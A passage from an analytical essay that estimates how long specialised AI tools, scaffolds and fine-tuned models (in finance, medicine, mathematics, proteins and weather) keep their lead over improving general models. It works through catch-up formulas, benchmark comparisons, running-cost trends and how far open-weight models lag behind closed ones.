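Both sides can therefore be right about the same tool. If someone needs a fixed job done, such as settling ordinary disputes between neighbours, plain models will eventually do it without scaffolding. Someone who always needs the best available performance, because the problems keep getting harder or an opponent is using the new models too, may benefit from scaffolding indefinitely. But they have to keep rebuilding it, so a funder who pays for only one version gets just the first few months of benefit.

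Benchmarks make scaffolding look more temporary than it is, because they are fixed sets of tasks that models eventually finish. Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without a scaffold, so a scaffold could add at most 9.6 points. IntuitionLabs lists scaffolded systems from Imbue and Confluence Lab at 95.1% and 97.9%, well above the unscaffolded models of early 2026, but those scores leave little room for further gains.

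### What AI companies are likely to absorb next

ARC Prize expects general improvements of this kind to move "behind the API", into the commercial models that developers pay to use. It expects the best results on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and from checks that application builders add themselves.

The first half of this prediction has a good precedent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how researchers first got models to reason step by step by prompting GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold it as o1. Refinement seems to be moving into models in the same way. On one puzzle from the first ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, much of which probably went on trying ideas and checking them. So the "plain" models that overtook Poetiq may have been running something like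 its loop internally. A general technique is therefore a poor asset for a small team, because the better it works, the more reason a large company has to copy it.

The evidence for the second half is more mixed. Task-specific scaffolding can improve performance enormously, but often only on the tasks it was built for. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 using three of its games, then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers hadn't seen. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. That limitation is acceptable if a team knows exactly which task matters, but a team that hopes its negotiation aid will also work for trade disputes, divorces and arms control should expect it to make no difference in some of them.

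Models may also write task-specific scaffolding themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the model built a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the guards patrolled. This is more a fall in the cost of scaffolding than absorption into the model, because the scaffolding is still there and useful, but nobody has to be paid to write it.

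Astra could also write a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game, and correct its tools when they were wrong. It got that feedback within seconds and for free, which few of the fields where funders want early tools can offer. Chollet and colleagues describe collecting knowledge of a field and building such checks as relatively expensive, specialised work, and expect it to limit which tasks people automate over the next year or two.

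## Do general models overtake systems trained for one field?

Developers can delete scaffolding in an afternoon when a better model arrives, but the expertise of a system trained for one field is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. They have to either repeat that training on the new model or keep using the old one.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, argued from earlier results that general models could not replace models trained for a field. Bloomberg also had an unusual asset in the financial documents its analysts had collected over forty years. The team trained the model from scratch on 569 billion tokens, drawn from a collection that was about half financial and half general text. On financial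 tasks it clearly beat the open general models of the time, including one more than three times its size.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of GPT-4, as of July 2023, with those published for BloombergGPT. The last column shows the best small model trained for that task alone. Scores are out of 100.

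| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

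GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons, so the catch-up time on those tasks was roughly zero. The financial training had helped, since BloombergGPT scored 75 on the second task and the older general models scored 51 to 53. But GPT-4's general improvements outweighed that benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason.

A general AI company could also collect much of the financial text that Bloomberg used. About four-fifths of it came from web pages, and only 5 billion of its 363 billion tokens came from Bloomberg's own articles and analyses.

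The small models held up better against general models than BloombergGPT did. The headline sorter used BERT, a language model from 2018, and the name finder used an even older statistical method. Both were cheap, but they depended on training text that matched the task. The name finder scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements and 17 after training on general text.

### Medical models and the models they started from

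In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, up from 67.2% for its predecessor (*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023). GPT-4 overtook it that November using a prompting method called Medprompt. Nori and colleagues put Med-Gemini, a later fine-tuned model from Google, at 91.1%, below what o1-preview scored with a plain prompt in September 2024. A general model with a plain prompt therefore took at most 16 months to match Med-PaLM 2.

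These comparisons don't isolate the effect of medical training. Med-PaLM 2 combined a better general model, medical fine-tuning and new prompts, and its rivals were built on different models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) provides a fairer test by comparing each of ten medical language models with the general model it was built from. The researchers looked for the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one can handicap the other, and checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

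When given three worked examples, the medical models did significantly better than their general counterparts in 26.7% of comparisons on questions about clinical notes, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven of these models on exam-style questions, where they won 12.1% of comparisons, lost 38.2% and tied in the rest. When the researchers trained both models in each pair further on the task itself, the medical models gained about 1.6% on exam-style questions and nothing reliable on clinical notes.

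The general models may already have trained on the same material. Most of the medical models had trained further on public medical papers, which AI companies also use. Even the general half of BloombergGPT's training data contained 21 billion tokens from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research.

Medical models also become outdated when the general models they are built on do. Jeong and colleagues note that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outscored a medical model with 70 billion weights built on the older Llama 2. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than general ones, partly because they were built on outdated models.

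By 2026 fine-tuning was working better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and scored them by how often each beat the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.50, while Gemma 3, the general model it was built on, scored 0.46. M2, from the Chinese company Baichuan, scored 0.55 and its starting model 0.50, although M2 had also learned to reason at length, which its starting model had not. A newer general model of about the same size narrowly beat M2 on questions with checkable answers but lost to it on open-ended ones. The largest general models still scored highest on both kinds.

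The clearest recent example is KMed-31B, which the South Korean company NAVER described in November 2026. Older medical models were mostly trained on additional medical text, whereas KMed was trained by having its answers to questions graded. If a question had a known answer, the grade depended on whether KMed's answer matched it. For conversations with patients and doctors, another AI model checked each reply against a list of criteria for that conversation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares KMed with Gemma 4, the general model it was built from, and with leading general models.

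| Test | Gemma 4 | KMed-31B | Best general model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 24 | 51 | 42 |
| HealthBench Professional (requests from clinicians) | 42 | 59 | 69 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge (published cases) | 78 | 78 | 89 |
| MedXpertQA (hard exam questions) | 59 | 59 | 71 |

KMed improved much more at conversation than at diagnosis. In the version that answers without reasoning first, its score for seeking missing information rose from 23 to 47, while its accuracy score rose from 35 to 44. KMed's lead on HealthBench Hard should also be discounted somewhat, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria and the scores don't adjust for length. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra.

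The team made many of the example answers by prompting a general model, Kimi K3, to ask about missing details and check the premises of each request. Someone using a strong general model might therefore get part of KMed's improvement from a good prompt. A rival could also produce similar training data quickly.

NAVER then applied the same training method to another model, Qwen 3.8, which comes close to showing how much a fine-tuning method still adds when the starting model is better. Qwen started at 36 on HealthBench Hard, about 12 points ahead of Gemma, and finished at 50, slightly below KMed. The method added 14 points to Qwen's score, compared with 28 to Gemma's. Qwen belongs to a different family of models, so this is only a rough guide to what would happen with Gemma's successor.

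Results also vary by task. In a June 2026 test on wound photographs the models had not seen, ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of the specialised medical models. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) reports that neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3. But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts ranked OpenEvidence, a tool that draws on the medical literature, above its rivals at answering real questions from clinical practice. OpenEvidence's strength may lie in its sources rather than in specially trained weights.

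### Mathematics, where the old system became a tool

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached that standard in July 2024 at the Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. People first translated the six problems into formal language. AlphaProof then searched through possible proof steps in the formal language Lean and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. It had already trained this way on millions of problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled only geometry, solved its problem in 19 seconds. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, though some solutions took up to three days.

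A year later a version of Google's general model, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI's experimental model also solved five of the six. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, credited advances in general-purpose training and the use of more computation while answering, rather than methods made for the task.

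The shortest reasonable estimate of the catch-up time is twelve months. Google had given its model extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. Neither company had released its model, and Gizmodo reported that the models people could use scored no more than 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. By the 2026 contest those gaps had closed. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported official perfect scores for models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. An American investor who tried the questions on four other leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, said they all got full marks.

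General models also moved on to research. In August 2026, OpenAI published results from its then unreleased Astra model on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with Lean-checked proofs.

Specialised systems had their biggest advantage in writing Lean proofs, because early general models were bad at it. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found that this advantage had shrunk. They had a general model refine its proofs repeatedly, using Lean's error messages and its own notes. This setup was competitive with much more complicated systems at a fraction of the cost. They add that specialised provers can go out of date because Lean and its library keep changing.

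Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained for Lean, solved eleven of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve, and *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes that system as Claude Code with a set of Lean tools. A difference of one problem is little evidence of which system is stronger, but Numina-Lean-Agent's result shows that a team could solve all twelve without training its own model.

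Aristotle, a specialised prover made by the company Harmonic, was useful for a while. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Aristotle translated them into Lean. By June *LeanMarathon* (2026) reported that its agents had formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on which Aristotle had failed after tens of hours. A mathematician had already formalised one of the seven with Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool.

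AlphaProof is also still used, as a tool for a general model. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a research system in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro plan the argument and draft a proof with gaps in it. They can then call AlphaProof to fill each gap with the kind of search DeepMind trained it to do.

Some of the earlier work also seems to have carried over into the general models. Thang Luong led DeepMind's work on AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024 and the Gemini olympiad project in 2025. In 2024 his team was already testing a system that worked in ordinary language. Gemini's extra training used reinforcement learning and theorem-proving data, which were also central to AlphaProof. Luong and Lockhart don't say how much came directly from the older systems.

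So Google's specialised work was superseded but not wasted. It is less clear whether that work made gold-level general models arrive sooner. OpenAI reached the same score in the same month and credited general methods, which suggests that such models would have arrived at about that time anyway. A funder would have more reason to count the year when AlphaProof was the best system available as a benefit if mathematicians had been able to use it then.

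### Proteins, weather and chess

In finance, medicine and mathematics, much of what a system needs to learn is written down, and general AI companies collect enormous amounts of text whether or not they care about the field. Specialised systems have a stronger position in fields where the important data are physical measurements.

AlphaFold 2 learned from measured protein structures. A general model trained on every paper about proteins would learn a lot of biology but get little practice at predicting those structures. AlphaFold 2's successor in 2024, AlphaFold 3, was another specialised system, and it could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

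Weather forecasting has developed similarly. DeepMind's 2023 system GraphCast learned from about four decades of global weather records and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The older method runs equations for the atmosphere on a supercomputer. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI system alongside its physics-based one. As in Sutton's chess example, a general method, here learning from data, gained ground through systems that could do only one job.

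These positions could still change. An AI company could train a general model on protein structures and weather records if it saw enough value in it. A general model that writes software well might also train a new specialised system. That would make the necessary expertise easier to obtain, but the measurements needed for training would be as scarce as before.

On this reasoning, the DNA-screening tool has better prospects than the negotiation aid. Developers could train the screening tool on laboratory results that show what a sequence does. They would train the negotiation aid mostly on transcripts, which resemble text already in general models' training data.

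Chess is a different case, because a program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, while a general model that reasons in words can consider only a few. At a public tournament in August 2025, general models made blunders that a decent club player would avoid. That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but AI companies have little incentive to close the gap, since a general model that can run software can run Stockfish.

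The same arrangement can work in medicine. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined general models with specialist models that each analyse one type of medical data. On three real clinical decision tasks, the combination did significantly better than either kind alone. A general model can make a specialised system more useful by giving access to people who could not operate it themselves, but the specialised system has to do its part of the job better than the general model would.

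### Winning on price or privacy

A small fine-tuned model can be worth having even when a general model is more capable. KMed is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* estimates KMed's price at $0.25 per million tokens, the price of Gemma 4. At that price, no model in the comparison offers better value, measured by average score.

Small or open models aren't always cheaper, though. Warner and colleagues found that the best open general model they tested cost more per question than the cheapest commercial ones, partly because it wrote out far more reasoning. Fine-tuning can lower the cost. Baichuan's larger medical model, M3, was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model it was built on, which reasoned at greater length.

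Whether the saving repays the cost of training depends mainly on how much people use the tool. Suppose fine-tuning a small model for the negotiation aid costs $50,000, each dispute uses 100,000 tokens, and a large general model would do the job equally well for $5 per million tokens. If the small model costs $0.25 per million, it saves about 48 cents a dispute and pays for itself after roughly 105,000 disputes. If the general model's price falls to $1, the saving drops to 7.5 cents and the small model needs about 667,000 disputes to pay for itself. A bank that sorts millions of headlines could easily reach such numbers, but a mediation charity probably couldn't.

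Falling prices matter much less to a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records elsewhere. It has to choose among models it can run itself, which rules out Claude Opus 5. KMed trails Claude by 10 points on clinicians' requests, but its 17-point gain over Gemma 4 is still an improvement for the hospital. The hospital would need to reconsider only when a better open model came out.

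## How many months a head start lasts

If a tool adds *b* points to a model's score on some scale, and general models gain *g* points a year on that scale, a model without the tool catches up in *b* ÷ *g* years. Few scales have figures for both *b* and *g*.

### Points on a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The units are therefore arbitrary, and the gap between two models' scores is more informative than either score alone.

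The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a tool that adds 5 points stays ahead for about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 of a year). At twice that pace, it would stay ahead for 2.1 months.

The head start is similar when measured with real releases. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a tool that added 5 points to it on release day would have reached 155. GPT-5.2 Pro passed that score 4.1 months later. People who didn't want to pay for a Pro version had to wait six months for GPT-5.3 Codex.

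Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heat. Unequal steps make it risky to assume that the next 5 points will take as long as the last 5, or be as useful, but they don't change which of two systems is ahead on a given date.

### Doublings of task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

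Time horizons have grown by doubling. If they double every *D* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. A tool that multiplies the horizon by *k* keeps its lead until this factor equals *k*, which happens when *t* = *D* × log₂ *k*. The lead therefore lasts one doubling time for each doubling that the tool provides.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

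If the horizon doubles every four months, a tool that doubles it has a four-month lead. A tool that lengthens it by half has a 2.3-month lead, and one that quadruples it has an eight-month lead.

Commercial coding tools may have no lead on this scale. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general scaffolds, it found no significant difference, so *k* was about 1 and the lead, log₂ *k*, was about zero doublings. METR thought the version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might do better in Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would give a lead of only four months.

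Single comparisons between models are very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A tool that doubled Opus 4.5's horizon to 10 hours would have lost its lead by then. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if its true horizon was at the bottom of that range, the tool would still have been well ahead.

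The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of these human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which is less than two weeks on a four-month lead. One plausible error, however, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

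### What a technique is worth in training computation

To measure a technique's compute-equivalent gain, Davidson and colleagues start with a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and measure how well it performs with the technique. They then estimate *C*′, the amount of training computation a model would need to perform equally well without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain, *G*, is *C*′ ÷ *C*.

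The estimates of *G* come from a search of published results, without any new training, for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so *G* was more than 20 on those tests. Toolformer could also use a translation system, but this made it no better at translation, so *G* was about 1 on that task.

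To turn *G* into months, we need the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gains from methods that use it more efficiently. If effective compute grows *r*-fold a year, an unaided model catches up after ln *G* ÷ ln *r* years. As before, a fivefold gain lasts about 8.4 months if *r* is 10. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows tenfold every half-year, so *r* rises to 100 and the lead falls to 4.2 months.

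The table applies the formula to some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. The growth rate of 10 is only an illustration.

| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of lead if *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Two question-answering benchmarks | About 2 | 3.6 |
| Choosing among thousands of candidate programs | Coding problems | About 6 | 9 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | School mathematics | About 9 | 11 |
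| Toolformer | Factual questions and mathematics | Over 20 | Over 16 |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | A set of language-understanding tests | Over 26 | Over 17 |
| Training on examples and ratings of helpful answers | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | Over 43 |

The last row shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it assumes AI companies will catch up through general progress alone. A company can also copy a technique, and then it doesn't have to wait for 3,900 times as much computation. AI companies now train all their leading models to follow instructions, and OpenAI likewise trained o1 to reason step by step.

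These estimates are also old. Most come from models at or below the level of GPT-3 or PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on newer models. Their definition also assumes that any extra computation goes into general training. AI companies now use much of it for reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, which probably closes gaps in those subjects faster. The method is still useful, but anyone planning a tool in 2026 would do better to measure the gain on a 2026 model.

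### Formulas and observed times

Epoch has scored several OpenAI models in both an ordinary version and a Pro version, which uses more computation on each answer. Pro versions provide a boost of known size, although they aren't outside tools. The first five rows of the table show how long it took a non-Pro model to beat each Pro version, and what the formula gives at 14 points a year. The remaining rows cover specialised tools whose boosts nobody has measured on the index.

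| Boost | Index points | Months by formula | Months observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro over o3 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro over GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro over GPT-5.4 | 2.06 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.5 | 3.04 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| BloombergGPT, most financial tasks | | | About 0 |
| Poetiq's loop, visual puzzles | | | 0.2 |
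| Medprompt, medical exam questions | | | 10 |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, olympiad problems | | | 12 |
| Med-PaLM 2, medical exam questions | | | At most 16 |

For the Pro versions, the formula is about right on average but predicts individual cases poorly. It gives an average of 1.3 months, and the observed average was 1.7. The largest boost was about ten times the smallest but lasted only five days longer, because a better model came out about every seven weeks whatever the size of the boost. The boosts are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro is nearly 6 points wide.

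So a small boost lasts until the next major release, and the launch date matters more than the size of the boost. OpenAI launched most of its Pro versions together with the ordinary ones, so their lead lasted nearly the whole interval between releases. A tool launched at a random point in a seven-week cycle would have an average of three and a half weeks before the next release. GPT-5.2 came out six days after ARC Prize verified Poetiq's score.

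Poetiq's case also shows that the index can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Gemini 3 Pro, the model inside Poetiq's loop, and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same index scores (153.1 and 153.3), but GPT-5.2 scored about 22 percentage points higher on the puzzles.

Extrapolating from scores on the task itself can fail too. On the medical exam questions, general models without Medprompt improved from 81.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) to 84.4% (GPT-4o, May 2024). At that rate, they would have reached Medprompt's 90.2% almost three and a half years after GPT-4's release. Instead, o1-preview passed it after 18 months, because OpenAI had found a new way to train it.

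The table can only include specialised tools that general models have caught up with. It leaves out tools that are still ahead, probably including AlphaFold, so the average of the last column would underestimate how long a head start lasts. The olympiad figure also counts general models that AI companies had not yet released.

### When general progress speeds up

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to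 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

The next table shows how long a 5-point boost would last at these rates. It applies METR's multiples to Epoch's 14 points a year. This probably makes the leads a little too short, because Epoch's trend runs to June 2026 and already includes some of the faster period.

| Pace of general progress | Points a year | Months a 5-point boost lasts |
|---|---|---|
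| Models without reasoning training, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 10 |
| Epoch's trend since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 times that trend (METR, all developers) | 20 | 3.1 |
| Twice that trend (METR, Anthropic) | 28 | 2.1 |
| 2.9 times that trend (METR's highest estimate) | 41 | 1.5 |

Toolmakers should probably plan around the middle rows. Their users can choose among all the companies' models, which is a reason to use the lower multiple. They also can't yet use a company's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one big jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included.

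Epoch's public scores are no clearer. The best score rose 12.2 points in the eight months from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 18 points a year. But no model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 before the end of August, and measuring to that date brings the pace back to 14 points a year.

METR's estimate is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the rest came from tasks with clear answers. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A team starting a twelve-month project should therefore estimate its head start using the pace it expects at launch, which may be faster than today's.

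When general progress speeds up, a tool that adds 5 points to the plain model's score still gives its first users all 5 points, but general models make up that difference sooner. If releases come twice as often and each is as big a step as before, the tool stays ahead for the same number of releases but half as many months.

The total benefit does fall when progress speeds up. If nobody updates the tool, its lead shrinks steadily from *b* points to zero over *b* ÷ *g* years, so the total is the area of a triangle, *b*² ÷ (2*g*). Doubling the pace of progress halves this total. Doubling the boost quadruples it, because the lead is twice as big and lasts twice as long. This assumes that every point is equally useful, so Lewis's objection applies, but it still suggests that one large improvement is worth more than several small ones in separate tools.

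### Moving the tool to a new model

These formulas all give the catch-up time for the tool as first built. If its builders can move it to each new model and it still adds 5 points, its users stay 4.3 months ahead of everyone else. Poetiq's loop came close to this across one change of model.

More often, the boost probably shrinks. NAVER's medical training method raised one model's score on difficult health conversations by 28 points, but added only 14 to another model that started from a higher score. If a 5-point boost halved like this with each new model, users would be 4.3 months ahead with the first model, 2.1 with the second and 1.1 with the third. The formula still works, but the team has to measure the boost again for each new model.

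### Tools that speed up their own replacement

Some tools also raise *g*. Programmers at Anthropic use Claude Code to build the next Claude, and METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration.

Only a very powerful tool would have much effect, though. Cotra reasons that if training computation grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of overall progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

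In the same model, a more ordinary tool that made every AI researcher work 20% faster would help them find better methods about 10% faster, since the square root of 1.2 is about 1.1. If those methods account for half of all progress, general models would improve about 5% faster, and a 5-point lead would shrink from 4.3 months to 4.1. Few toolmakers need to worry about this effect, and someone building a negotiation aid can ignore it.

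### Tasks that improve more slowly than the index

The rates in this section come mostly from coding, mathematics and other work whose answers a computer can check. The tasks in METR's original measurements all involved software engineering or research. Funders often want tools for work that is harder to grade, where progress may be slower.

The best recent evidence is METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This shows that models are weaker at such tasks, but not necessarily that they are improving at them more slowly.

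*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap doesn't affect how long a lead lasts, which depends on growth, not the starting level. But Naam also found that task length in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If task length doubles every eight months instead of every four, a tool that doubles it has a lead of eight months instead of four.

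How long a negotiation aid's head start lasts depends on how fast general models improve at settling disputes, which is not known. If they improve at this a third as fast as they do on the index, a boost worth 5 index points would last about 13 months instead of 4.3. The team could estimate the rate by giving each new model the same practice disputes without the aid, preferably before it starts building.

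## When to build now and when to wait

Whether to build a tool now depends on how fast its costs are falling, compared with what people would gain from having it in the meantime. Even a long head start may not be worth the money if the same tool will cost a fraction as much next year. But if the tool is cheap and people need it now, building it can be worthwhile even for a short head start.

Toolmakers pay once to build a tool, then pay to run it each time someone uses it. Most of the good measurements are of the running cost.

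### The price of running a model

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work at Epoch AI on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

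The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest soon after that level first becomes available, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a team that needs the newest capabilities gains most from a short wait, while a team whose tool already works on an old, cheap model gains much less.

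Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of a fixed level of quality fell somewhat more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about 3-fold of this to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. For software engineering, they had too little data to rule out no fall at all. The cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. So a team's running costs fall if it keeps quality fixed, but may rise steeply if it always moves to the best model.

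*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, a fall in price of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. It uses posted prices across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for capability. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, and there was none from January to July 2026. The prices of existing models barely moved. A toolmaker therefore saves money mainly by switching models, and may gain nothing from waiting between releases.

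| Source | Period | What it tracks | Fall in a year | Months for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Three years to early 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a fixed score, leaving out reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold | 2.1 at the median |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cheapest way to run a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 |
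| Roodman and Bye | About three years to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | 3.2 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Posted price per token, adjusted for capability | 40% | 16 |

These estimates can all be right, because the price of the cheapest adequate model can fall much faster than prices across the whole market. A negotiation aid needs only one model that is good enough, so its running costs could fall at roughly Epoch's rate. But that assumes a cheap model with a good science score also handles disputes well, which the team would have to test. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data included too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

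### How soon open models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days each major open model is behind, starting from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until a better open model appears. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

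Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. These lags start from the public release of a closed model, but AI companies may have reached the same level earlier in private.

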